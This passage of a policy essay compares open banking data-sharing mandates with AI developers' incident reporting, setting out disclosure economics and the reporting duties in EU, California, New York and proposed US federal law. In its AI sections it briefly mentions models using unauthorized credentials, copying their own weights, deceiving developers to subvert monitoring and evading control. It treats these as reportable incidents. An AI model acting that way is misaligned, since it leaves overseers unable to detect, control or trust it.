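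Some failures may be deliberate. The CFPB wrote in its 2024 rule that banks may limit or refuse sharing "to protect their market position", as quoted by the Consumer Federation of America (2025) in its comments on the plan to rewrite the rule. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, and doing so would be difficult because an outside firm usually can't tell a deliberately poor API from a badly built one.

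### Whether customers trust the system

Even a well-designed API is useless if customers won't agree to share their data through it. CGAP, a financial inclusion group based at the World Bank, has run the most informative surveys on this. *Success in Open Finance Requires Trust* covers Brazil, and *Trust and Awareness Will Be Key for Open Finance Adoption in India* covers India's system of licensed "account aggregators". *Convenience Drives Rapid Adoption of Account Aggregators in India* reports a second Indian survey, conducted with Sahamati, the industry body for account aggregators.

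| Survey | Sample | Had heard of the system | Would share data for benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, July 2023 | 2,000 people, nationally representative | 48% knew it by name | 27% |
| India, November 2023 to January 2024 | About 2,000 smartphone users | 12% | About 20% |
| India, late 2024 | 1,860 smartphone users | 30% of those who had not used it for a loan | 30% |

In Brazil, men were more willing to share data than women (32% against 23%), and people in the highest income group were almost twice as likely to be willing as those in the lowest (36% against 19%). The gap was even wider between respondents with two or more bank accounts and those with one (33% against 13%), perhaps because people with a single account have less to gain from combining their data.

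Distrust is only one reason people don't share their data. Among Brazilians who had not joined open banking, 31% said they were unaware of the system and 26% were not interested, while only 9% mentioned security. Distrust was a much bigger factor in the first Indian survey, where 73% of those unwilling to use an account aggregator were uncomfortable with a third party handling their data. Aggregators are meant partly to protect customers by managing consent, but their involvement seems to have put some people off.

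In India, the proportion willing to share rose within about a year from 18% (the later survey's figure for 2023) to 30%, and another 41% said they would consider it. Familiarity is a more likely explanation for the increase than the creation of the system, which already existed at the time of the first survey. The central bank's publicity campaigns, which 79% of respondents considered effective, may have helped. By the later survey, the main reasons for refusing were that people did not understand the process or knew nobody who had used it.

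These surveys can't show whether people trust a mandatory system more than a voluntary one. Brazil requires banks to take part, and its 27% was higher than India's first result but lower than India's second. The Indian surveys also left out people without smartphones. No study appears to have isolated the effect of a mandate on customers' trust. Eroglu and colleagues list how different frameworks affect trust as a question for future research.

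### How firms come to trust each other

Banks have a different worry. When a company's computer requests a customer's data, the bank must decide within seconds whether to send them, even though it may never have heard of the company.

Accreditation deals with part of this problem. A regulator checks a company before allowing it to request data, so each bank doesn't have to investigate every app. Like a common API, this reduces duplicated work. If 10 banks vetted 20 apps separately, they would carry out up to 200 checks, while a regulator would need only 20. But accreditation costs money, which is a particular burden for small fintechs and gives them another reason to keep scraping.

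A central directory lists the firms the regulator has accredited, so a bank's system can automatically confirm that a request comes from one of them. In the EU, firms identify themselves with digital certificates. When the Brexit transition period ended on December 31, 2020, British firms lost their EU certificates, and the number of active providers in Eroglu and colleagues' data dropped immediately. Everyone depends on central infrastructure, so a failure there could interrupt sharing even between firms whose own systems work.

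European banks objected that PSD2 made them liable for fraudulent use of data they could not fully control, and American banks had a similar complaint about the 2024 rule. Lux and Zhao explain that regulators would supervise banks' data security proactively, but would generally act against some of the companies receiving the data only after a problem had occurred. A bank that expects to pay for other companies' mistakes has a legitimate reason to be cautious, but it can also use that reason as an excuse to obstruct data sharing. Clear liability rules would make it easier to tell whether a bank is being cautious or obstructive.

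Consent controls mainly serve the customer. The Commission has proposed that banks provide a dashboard where customers can see which firms have access to their data and withdraw that access. In Brazil, consent expires after 12 months unless the customer renews it. Customers who withdraw consent haven't necessarily lost trust. A report by the Australian Banking Association and the consultancy Accenture found that customers revoked 51% of data-sharing arrangements, but fintechs replied that many services, such as loan applications, need the data only once.

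None of these measures requires mandatory participation by banks. A voluntary scheme could make accreditation, liability terms and consent controls conditions of joining. American banks and fintechs already write some of these protections into their contracts.

### Who pays for access

PSD2 gave outside firms free access to payment accounts, and the CFPB's 2024 rule would also have prohibited banks from charging for the data it covered. In 2025, before any bank had to comply, JPMorgan Chase proposed charging outside firms for access to its customers' data. Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Seeks Comments on Bank Fees as Consumer-Data Rule Reworked* (2025) reports that the CFPB then asked for views on whether it could legally bar such charges.

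Banks argue that secure APIs are expensive to maintain and that Section 1033 does not prohibit them from recovering reasonable costs. Critics worry that fees would protect established banks from competitors. Both could be right, depending on the price. Apps often check accounts in the background, so even small fees could add up. At a hypothetical one cent per request, an app that checked an account four times a day would pay about $1.20 a month per customer, possibly more than a free budgeting app earns from each one. A duty to share data therefore achieves little if banks can charge whatever they like for access.

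The CFPB seems to be looking for a compromise. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Spotlights Data-Access Fees* (2026), it has considered letting banks charge for data requests after a certain number of free ones. Trade groups for fintech, cryptocurrency and retail companies still want a federal rule, and in a July 2026 letter they urged the CFPB to finalize one (American Fintech Council, *Joint Trade Acting Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) Director Russell Vought*, 2026). But a rule may not end the dispute. Berry (2026), in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, reports that experts expect banks or fintechs to sue, depending on the details of the fees.

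Under the Commission's proposals, basic access to payment accounts would remain free, although banks could charge for "premium" services beyond the legal minimum. Companies holding other financial data, such as data on savings and mortgages, could ask for reasonable compensation if they shared it through a scheme whose members develop common standards. The Commission's reason for the difference is largely historical, since free access and working APIs already exist for payment accounts but not for the other data.

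### Colangelo's criticism of the EU model

Colangelo argues that the CFPB was about to repeat Europe's mistakes. The EU made banks give outsiders access but didn't set a technical standard or let banks charge, so they had little incentive to build more than the minimum. It also made banks share with fintechs and large technology companies without requiring those companies to share anything in return. (Australia, by contrast, requires companies that receive data to share equivalent data.)

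He also doubts that the US needs a mandate at all. He says mandates are usually justified by too little competition among banks and by widespread screen scraping. The US banking industry is unusually fragmented, and he believes it was already moving from scraping to APIs voluntarily. His point about fragmentation is strong, but the CFPB's estimates give less support to his point about scraping, since the number of scraping attempts had probably risen.

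The Commission responds to the complaint about standards by saying that Europe's have largely converged and that aggregators reduce the remaining friction. Lux and Zhao, who cite Colangelo's paper, instead conclude from the international evidence that open banking needs a standardized technological foundation to succeed. They note that even in Singapore and India, which they classify as market-led, the state played a large part in building one. This is a good argument for a common standard, but not necessarily for a duty to share. Colangelo accepts that a British-style standard would at least address the power of the aggregators, so he is closer to Lux and Zhao than his opposition to the CFPB's rule suggests.

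The UK's experience also counts against the claim that free access leads to poor APIs. Like EU banks, British banks had to provide basic access for free, yet outside firms were much happier with the result in the UK. Lack of payment therefore can't fully explain the EU's difficulties. The common standard probably helped, but the UK also had a dedicated body overseeing the work and only nine banks to monitor.

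## Why AI developers withhold safety information

AI developers' reluctance to share safety information is more puzzling than banks' reluctance to share customer data, since sharing that data makes it easier for competitors to win the customers. A developer with a good safety record should want people to know about it, and once the safest developers have published their records, people will start to wonder whether the others have worse ones. Economists have formalized this reasoning in models where companies disclose even unflattering information without any legal duty.

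### Why silence can look bad

Economists call the argument "unravelling". *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) uses the example of a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product. He can withhold any of the data but can't lie about them. The buyer knows this and assumes the worst about anything missing, so the salesman does best by revealing everything. Sanford Grossman published essentially the same argument, also in 1981.

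Suppose five AI developers had 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 incidents last year. Customers, investors and regulators know these five numbers, but not which developer each belongs to. They treat any developer that has not disclosed its number as if it had the average of the numbers not yet disclosed. Suppose also, for now, that disclosure costs nothing.

If five developers had 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 incidents and none publishes its record, observers assume that each had the average of 4. The developer with none can do better by publishing. The average for the other four is then 5, so the developer with 2 publishes as well, followed by the developer with 4. The average for the last two is 7, so the developer with 6 publishes too. The developer with 8 doesn't need to publish, because everyone can work out its record.

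Nobody in this example wants to reveal bad news. Each developer discloses only to avoid being mistaken for a worse one.

*Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that the argument depends on antifraud laws strong enough to keep sellers truthful. California's SB 53 helps by prohibiting materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But Milgrom also assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he acknowledges is an extreme assumption. This assumption is usually false for an AI developer's internal incidents.

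### When disclosure is costly

In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia showed that a fixed cost of disclosure stops unravelling partway. Suppose publishing its record harms a developer as much as 1.5 extra incidents would. The silent developer with the fewest incidents then publishes only if its incident count plus 1.5 is below the average observers assume for silent developers.

| Developers still silent | Average that observers assume | Best silent developer's incidents | Incidents plus cost of 1.5 | Does it publish? |
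|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4 | 0 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | Yes |
| 4, 6, 8 | 6 | 4 | 5.5 | Yes |
| 6, 8 | 7 | 6 | 7.5 | No |

The developer with 6 incidents would be at 7.5 if it published but is at 7 if it stays silent, so it stays silent. The developer with 8 does the same. Observers treat both as having 7, which makes the developer with 8 look better than it is and is slightly unfair to the one with 6.

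In this example, publishing improves the apparent record of the best of *k* silent developers by *k* − 1 incidents, so that developer publishes only if the cost is lower. A cost of 2.5 would also keep the developer with 4 incidents silent, and no developer would publish at a cost above 4. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarizes Verrecchia's general result that a higher fixed cost raises the threshold for disclosure.

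The 1.5 covers only the harm to a developer from the disclosure itself, since the number of incidents already reflects the embarrassment of having had them. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, list several such harms in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. A report could give competitors commercially sensitive information or increase a developer's legal liability, and a developer may not want to take these risks unless it knows its competitors will too. Details of safeguards could also help attackers, although Charnock and colleagues note that describing alignment methods generally reveals no specific weakness. They add that developers may keep quiet about safeguards simply because the evidence shows the safeguards are weak.

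Verrecchia later found that firms are more willing to disclose precise information, because withholding it harms them more. Information about AI failures is often imprecise. For example, a developer may know that a model behaved strangely in one test but not how often it would do so in normal use. An outsider who hadn't heard about the test would have little reason to penalize the developer for not disclosing the result.

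### When observers don't know whether there is anything to disclose

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information that would not help competitors, such as earnings forecasts. One answer is that shareholders can't tell whether a manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, calls this uncertainty "probabilistic information endowment".

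The effect appears when the example includes five more developers, which also averaged 4 incidents but monitored their models too poorly to know their own numbers. Disclosure is free again. The developers with 0, 2 and 4 incidents publish, as before. The silent group is now the five that don't know their records and the two with 6 and 8 incidents. Its average is (5 × 4 + 6 + 8) ÷ 7, or about 4.9.

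The developer with 6 incidents would now look worse if it published its record than if it stayed silent, even though publishing costs nothing. The developer with 8 looks almost as safe as the average developer if it stays silent. Two developers that didn't know their own records would have been enough to keep the developers with 6 and 8 incidents silent.

An AI developer may have no record of an incident because it never detected the failure, which is most likely when a model works inside the company on long tasks whose transcripts nobody reads in full. It may also notice a failure but not classify it as an incident. For example, an engineer who sees a model use a password it wasn't supposed to have might treat this as a software bug and just fix the permissions. In both cases the developer can truthfully say that it knows of no incidents, and outsiders can't tell it apart from a developer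 that is hiding several.

Classification also affects what a published incident count means. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) explains that raw counts combine how readily people notice and report incidents, how widely they use a system, and how often each use causes harm. A developer that reports eight incidents may therefore have a safer model than one that reports none, because the higher count could come from having more users or better monitoring.

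A company that publishes figures on harmful incidents can look far worse than one that never counted them. Mengesha and colleagues searched a public database for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but their estimate of the number of cases rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Some of the 2025 entries covered many cases, including one that drew on a statement by OpenAI about its own users.

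Selective publication is another problem. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only some of the salesman's data, and found that the salesman reports the most favourable items. A developer that runs hundreds of evaluations and publishes a short summary can similarly choose the most favourable results. Sceptical readers can assume that the omitted results are worse, but they still don't learn what those results were.

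### The free-rider problem

Even a developer that doesn't mind looking bad may withhold information, because most of the benefit goes to other companies. Suppose one of six developers discovers a way around a safeguard that all of them use. Reporting it would cost the developer 5 units, including staff time and lost commercial advantage, and would save each of the five competitors 2 units, or 10 in total. The total savings are twice the cost, but the developer would bear the whole cost and gain nothing, so it doesn't send the report.

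Companies face the same problem when they share information about cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* notes that competitors can use what a company shares without contributing anything in return.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled this with two firms. Each decides how much to spend on security, and each benefits from part of the other's spending if the other shares what it learns. Firm 1 chooses its spending, *x*₁, to minimize

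P(*x*₁, θ₂*x*₂)·L + *x*₁

where P is the probability of a security breach, L is the loss from a breach, *x*₂ is firm 2's spending, and θ₂ is the proportion of its security information that firm 2 shares. Firm 2 has the same problem in reverse.

In the simplest version of the model, information from the other firm directly replaces a firm's own spending. Suppose each firm would spend 10 alone. If an enforceable agreement makes both share half of what they learn, each spends 6.67 and receives the equivalent of 3.33 from the other, so both are as secure as before for two-thirds of the cost. But if firm 1 stops sharing, firm 2 has to spend 10 again, while firm 1 still receives half of what firm 2 learns and needs to spend only 5. Firm 1 saves money at firm 2's expense. Firm 2 can do the same, and if both stop sharing, each spends 10 again.

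Gordon and colleagues prove that in their general model, if firms can choose how much to share, the only stable outcome is that they share nothing. The model assumes that a firm never profits from a competitor's breach, which favors sharing. A firm that could win the competitor's customers after a breach would have even less reason to share.

In practice, companies do share some information. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company told no one about a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an industry sharing centre. Members of the Frontier Model Forum also exchange information about vulnerabilities under a voluntary agreement. The prediction that AI developers will share nothing is therefore too pessimistic, but they may well share too little.

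Compulsory sharing would not completely solve the problem either. In the model, two firms that must share still spend less on security than would be best for both together, because each ignores how its spending benefits the other. In some versions they end up less secure than without sharing, although they save more money than they lose from the weaker security.

### The argument for a mandate

The argument that the law should force developers to share safety information has five premises:

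1. Developers have safety information that other people need and can't get elsewhere.
2. Without a duty, developers will share too little of it.
3. A duty would bring out more useful information.
4. The extra information would be worth the cost.
5. No less coercive arrangement would do as well.

**Other people can't get the information elsewhere.** This premise holds much better for internal failures and near misses than for the harm that released products cause. Outsiders already discover a great deal. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents since 2016 from three public databases. But these databases rely largely on the news media, and journalists seldom hear about internal failures and near misses.

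Repeated dealings among a few firms are a better reason than reputation to doubt that developers will share too little. Unravelling, in which each disclosure puts pressure on the remaining firms to disclose, is unlikely to go far when disclosure is costly and outsiders can't tell who has something to hide. But suppose that each of the six developers has a report like the one above every month. If they all share, each loses 5 by sharing its own report and receives five reports worth 2 each, for a net gain of 5. A developer that withholds its report gains 10 that month instead of 5, but if the others then exclude it permanently, it loses 5 in every later month. Ignoring interest, sharing is worthwhile as long as the arrangement has at least a 50% chance of surviving from each month to the next.

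That threshold is low for a handful of companies that expect to be in business for years. However, the calculation assumes that the other companies always notice a withheld report. If they notice only one in ten, the arrangement must have at least a 91% chance of surviving each month (1 ÷ 1.1).

*Cooperating against Catastrophe (2026)* uses similar reasoning about the race to develop more capable AI. In its model, the threat that everyone will race in the future can persuade companies to hold back now, although a race remains possible. Companies can usually see when a competitor releases a more capable model, but they can't see when it withholds an incident report, so repeated dealings probably do less to encourage incident reporting than to encourage restraint in development.

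A duty to disclose may not bring out more useful information, because a company can't report what it doesn't know and the duty may make it prefer not to know. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) develops this argument for companies that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. Without a duty, a company can publish good results and withhold bad ones. If it must publish both, testing is worth less to it, so it tests less.

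The ten developers in the earlier example show how the freedom to withhold bad results can give a developer a reason to test. Suppose one of them doesn't know its record, which is equally likely to be 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. If the law requires every developer that knows its record to publish it, observers conclude that a silent developer doesn't know its own, and assume 4. Testing and publishing would also show 4 on average, so testing doesn't improve the developer's expected reputation. Without that requirement, observers assume about 4.9 for a silent developer. If the developer tests, it can publish a 0, 2 or 4 and conceal a 6 or 8, which lowers its average apparent record to about 3.1.

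In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, a company that must disclose its findings still gains from testing because it can adjust its price to the risk, but it gains less than under voluntary disclosure. They conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Charnock and colleagues report a similar worry that AI developers may avoid examining their own governance too closely if they would have to publish unfavourable findings.

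Part of the answer is that AI developers have other reasons to test. They need their models to work, and a misbehaving internal model puts their own staff and computers at risk. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) also found that voluntary disclosure can make sellers spend too much on acquiring information, so some of the lost testing may not have been worth its cost. That seems less reassuring for AI safety, where the usual complaint is too little testing.

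A law could instead require testing as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a duty to disclose would clearly be desirable if the government could perfectly control how much companies investigate. In practice, regulators know too little to do this. American bicycle makers must test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but no longer. An AI developer can likewise run every required test and miss a failure that nobody thought to test for.

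A duty to disclose may also produce reports that satisfy the law but give readers little information. US securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the companies' filings before and after each one. In half of the cases, the company did not mention the relevant type of risk before or after the incident. In another 845, it disclosed that type of risk both before and after. It left the passage unchanged after 45% of these 845 incidents, and changed the wording without adding anything about the risk after another 44%. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents in their filings.

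These results are evidence against vague duties more than against mandates in general. The law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, not to list incidents, so omitting an incident does not necessarily break the law. The study also excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. A duty to report a defined event by a set date is harder to meet with boilerplate. But after the US securities regulator issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to disclose cyber risks whether or not they were particularly exposed, and the disclosures became less useful for predicting later breaches.

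A badly enforced duty to report could make concealment more rewarding. *No news is good news* examines markets in which the risk of lawsuits leads investors to expect companies to disclose bad news. Investors then take silence as a sign that nothing has gone wrong, so a company can hide bad news by staying silent. If people assume that AI developers obey a reporting law, a developer that breaks it by staying silent will look safer than it would have without the law.

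**The benefits of sharing the information would outweigh the drawbacks.** For AI, this premise has less evidence behind it than the others, though there is some encouraging evidence from other industries. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study which found that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. The main difficulty is that recipients must be able to use the reports. Kolt and colleagues warn that governments may lack the expertise to analyze them or the security to protect them, and a stolen collection of AI vulnerabilities would be very useful to criminals. Sending sensitive details to only a few recipients reduces this danger, but then fewer people can learn from them.

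**No arrangement less coercive than a mandate would work as well.** The most serious alternative is conditional participation. Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers that contribute information should receive it. In the example with six developers, withholding a report would then save 5 but forfeit 10, so each would contribute. Kolt and colleagues also suggest that developers pay a deposit on joining and get it back gradually if they participate in good faith. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling (2026)* favoured safe harbours, which would reduce the fear of punishment.

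Reciprocity is a weak incentive for a developer that has little to learn from its competitors. If a leading developer valued each competitor's report at 0.5 instead of 2, it would gain 2.5 from their reports and lose 5 by sharing its own, so it would not take part, even though its report was worth 10 to the others. Reciprocity also rewards contributing, whatever the report contains, so a developer could send trivial reports and keep the important ones. Anonymity protects reputations, but Kolt and colleagues admit that readers may be able to identify a developer from the evaluations it describes. Readers could often do this because there are so few frontier developers.

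A law could require a short report of every serious incident and use safe harbours and reciprocity to encourage developers to share more detail. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025)* recommends a related combination, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. The case for mandatory reporting is strongest for serious internal incidents, which outsiders are unlikely to discover and developers have strong reasons to hide. It is weaker for near misses and new attack methods, because a mandate could discourage companies from looking for them and developers can benefit from sharing this information with each other.

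### How far the comparison with banks holds

As in open banking, a few large companies hold the safety information and would rather not share it, although incident reports are very different from bank statements.

| | Bank sharing account data | AI developer reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Does a record already exist? | Yes, the bank needs it to run the account | Only if the developer detects and records the failure |
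| Who decides what to send? | The customer chooses, and a standard can define the format | The developer decides whether the event qualifies and how to describe it |
| Whose conduct does it describe? | Mainly the customer's | The developer's own |
| Who wants it sent? | The customer, in return for a service | Regulators, competitors and the public |
| Who can check it? | The customer, who knows her own finances | Often nobody outside the company |

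A bank will keep recording its customers' balances even if the law makes it share them. Polinsky and Shavell's problem therefore hardly arises with a mandate for banks, but it does with one for AI developers.

Verification is also much easier in banking. Eroglu and colleagues list success rates and response times among the measures of an open banking system's performance. A regulator can send a bank's API a thousand requests and count how many fail. But a regulator can't ask an AI developer about an incident it doesn't know occurred, so it would need other evidence, such as the developer's internal logs, inspections or employees who report wrongdoing.

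The lessons about customer demand don't apply to AI incidents either. A customer who wants a loan has a reason to make her bank send the data, and will probably complain if it doesn't. Often nobody has a similar reason to press for an AI incident report. Someone harmed by a released model may not know that AI was involved, and an internal failure may have harmed nobody yet. The benefits of reporting are spread across people who will never know that a report helped them, so a reporting scheme can't rely on them to demand reports.

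Common formats are still worth having because they would make reports from different developers easier to compare. But developers would also have to agree on what the terms mean, as banks do with an account balance. Otherwise, two developers could fill in the same form and disagree about whether a model that ignored an instruction had caused an incident.

Requiring the largest holders of information to share it also makes sense for AI. As with the UK's nine banks, a law that covers a handful of developers could reach most of the market. Leaving out small firms is more worrying in AI than in banking, though, because a small developer could have the most serious incident of the year, while a small bank's absence disadvantages only its own customers.

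Model evaluations resemble bank data more closely than incident reports do, because a tester with access to the model can repeat the developer's tests. Anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework, but finding out whether its staff follow it requires access to the company.

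## What AI laws require developers to report

The laws in force define a reportable incident mainly by the harm it has caused, so they don't cover many of the serious internal failures that most need mandatory reporting. The EU and California already require frontier developers to report incidents, and New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect in January 2027. Two bills in Congress would cover many more events.

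### The EU's two reporting duties

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires reports from companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 73 requires reports from providers of AI systems with high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants.

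Both articles require reports of a "serious incident". An incident or malfunction is serious if it causes at least one of these outcomes, even indirectly:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Sidhu and colleagues observe that this definition is based on harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses.

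Under Article 73, providers report to national market surveillance authorities, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Providers have 2 days to report if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, 10 days if someone died, and 15 days otherwise. The EU has deferred some of the duties on high-risk systems, so Article 73 does not yet have its full effect.

According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Article 55 sets no deadline in days. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents applies only to Article 73, according to the law firm Freshfields.

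The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident fits general-purpose models badly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article from the legal research organization LawAI, explains that the EU first wrote the Act for systems with a specific purpose, then added rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT without adapting the definition. "Property" in the definition also seems to mean physical objects, so if a model broke into a company's network and copied its files, the attack might not count as a serious incident.

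The Commission has tried to fix this through its guidelines, which treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. Examples include cyberattacks and the copying of a model's parameters, including by the model itself. LawAI infers that the guidelines cover attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. This reading is sensible, but the guidelines don't bind companies or courts, so a developer could still rely on the Act's narrower wording.

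The Act is also limited to models that a company has placed on the EU market. Some legal scholars think that a model intended for that market must comply from the start of its development. But it is unclear whether Article 55 covers an incident that involves only a research model the developer never intends to release.

### What signing the EU code changes

Signing the code of practice doesn't create the duty to report serious incidents, but it makes the duty more specific. A signatory agrees to report serious cybersecurity breaches to which its model contributed, directly or indirectly, so it can't easily argue that only physical damage counts. The code also replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines, which run from when the signatory learns that its model was involved:

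| What the incident led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The signatory must then update its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The initial report can therefore be brief, and the signatory can explain the incident once it has investigated.

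The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code. A provider that hasn't signed can more easily dispute what Article 55 requires. Whether or not a provider has signed, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. EU regulators must keep the information confidential, although LawAI points out that Article 78(5) of the Act allows them to share it with US regulators.

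### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, lists them:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or modifies or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
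2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

"Catastrophic risk" has a demanding definition. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

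- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acted without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evaded the control of its developer or user

A foreign government could therefore steal the weights of an unreleased frontier model without triggering a report, if nobody was hurt. The act also would not normally require a report if a released chatbot's advice led to one person's death, because the harm would be too small to count as a catastrophic risk and the developer would not have lost control of the model.

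The narrow definition was a political compromise. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by limiting some reportable categories to events that actually caused harm, excluding models below the computing threshold, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it or wanted further amendments.

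The deception category is the only one that doesn't require harm, but a developer has to judge whether the behavior demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. LawAI argues in its recommendations for amending the act that developers can't make this judgment with confidence. A company that honestly disagreed with the state about a model's behavior could decide not to report it.

A developer that has met the 15-day or 24-hour deadline may amend its report but doesn't have to. The public can also report incidents through Cal OES's online portal, although the office only has to review reports from developers.

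Large developers' summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use could reveal some of the problems that the incident definition misses. But the act requires a developer to summarize only the assessments it chooses to conduct, so the developer can limit what the state learns by assessing its internal models less thoroughly. Polinsky and Shavell identified this weakness in disclosure duties generally.

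Other developers may learn little from the incident reports California receives. The state can share them with the federal government, the governor, the legislature and appropriate state agencies, but LawAI notes that the state has no authority to share them with other developers whose models might fail in the same way. The state's annual summary will go to the governor and the legislature. It can't include details that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, and it may describe few incidents because the definition of an incident is so narrow.

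California may soon broaden its definition of a critical safety incident. Executive Order N-9-26 directs state officials to recommend amendments to the act, including a new definition that covers loss of control. LawAI wants the state to require reports of stolen model weights, autonomous cyberattacks and circumvented controls, whether or not anyone was hurt.

### New York, Illinois and other countries

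New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation. An earlier version of the law used thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version adopts California's definition. Developers must therefore report the same kinds of incident in New York as in California, but sooner.

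Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. California's SB 53 inspired both the Illinois and New York laws, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53. Illinois goes further on verification by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. These audits could help with incident reporting if auditors look for events that a developer should have reported.

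Few other countries have comparable laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, including the EU. Only 22% of the provisions it examined on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses and incident reporting were in binding law. Duties to report incidents mostly come from older industry-specific regulations, which apply to companies that use AI, such as financial firms, and not to the company that trained the model.

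### Existing federal law in the US

No US federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous model behavior. The Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes several narrower duties. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people about certain leaks of personal data, and some federal laws require the same in industries such as healthcare.

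These rules protect investors and people whose data have leaked. A developer that finds during testing that its model deceives its operators may have no clear duty to tell anyone if no data have leaked and no investor has lost money.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on July 23. It copies much of California's wording but drops the requirement that stolen weights or loss of control result in death or bodily injury. It still requires a materially increased catastrophic risk before deception by a model becomes reportable.

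A developer would have to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it had occurred. The developer couldn't wait until it had finished investigating. If there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

The bill would apply to every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its revenue. Any of them could be fined up to $1 million per violation, whereas California's law exempts smaller frontier developers from fines. Each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so a developer that filed a report 30 days late could be fined up to $30 million.

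The bill would require large developers to register and send summaries of risks from internal use. It defines a large developer as one that had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI over the past three years. California's definition uses only revenue, so a well-funded company with no products can count as small.

The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. This could become a problem as training methods improve, because developers will be able to build equally dangerous models with less computing power. LawAI makes the same criticism of California's fixed threshold and recommends that frontier developers report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models.

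Reports under the FRONTIER Act would be confidential, although state attorneys general could opt in to receive them and could sue developers that broke the law. In return, states could no longer impose their own incident-reporting duties, including those in the California, New York and Illinois acts, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

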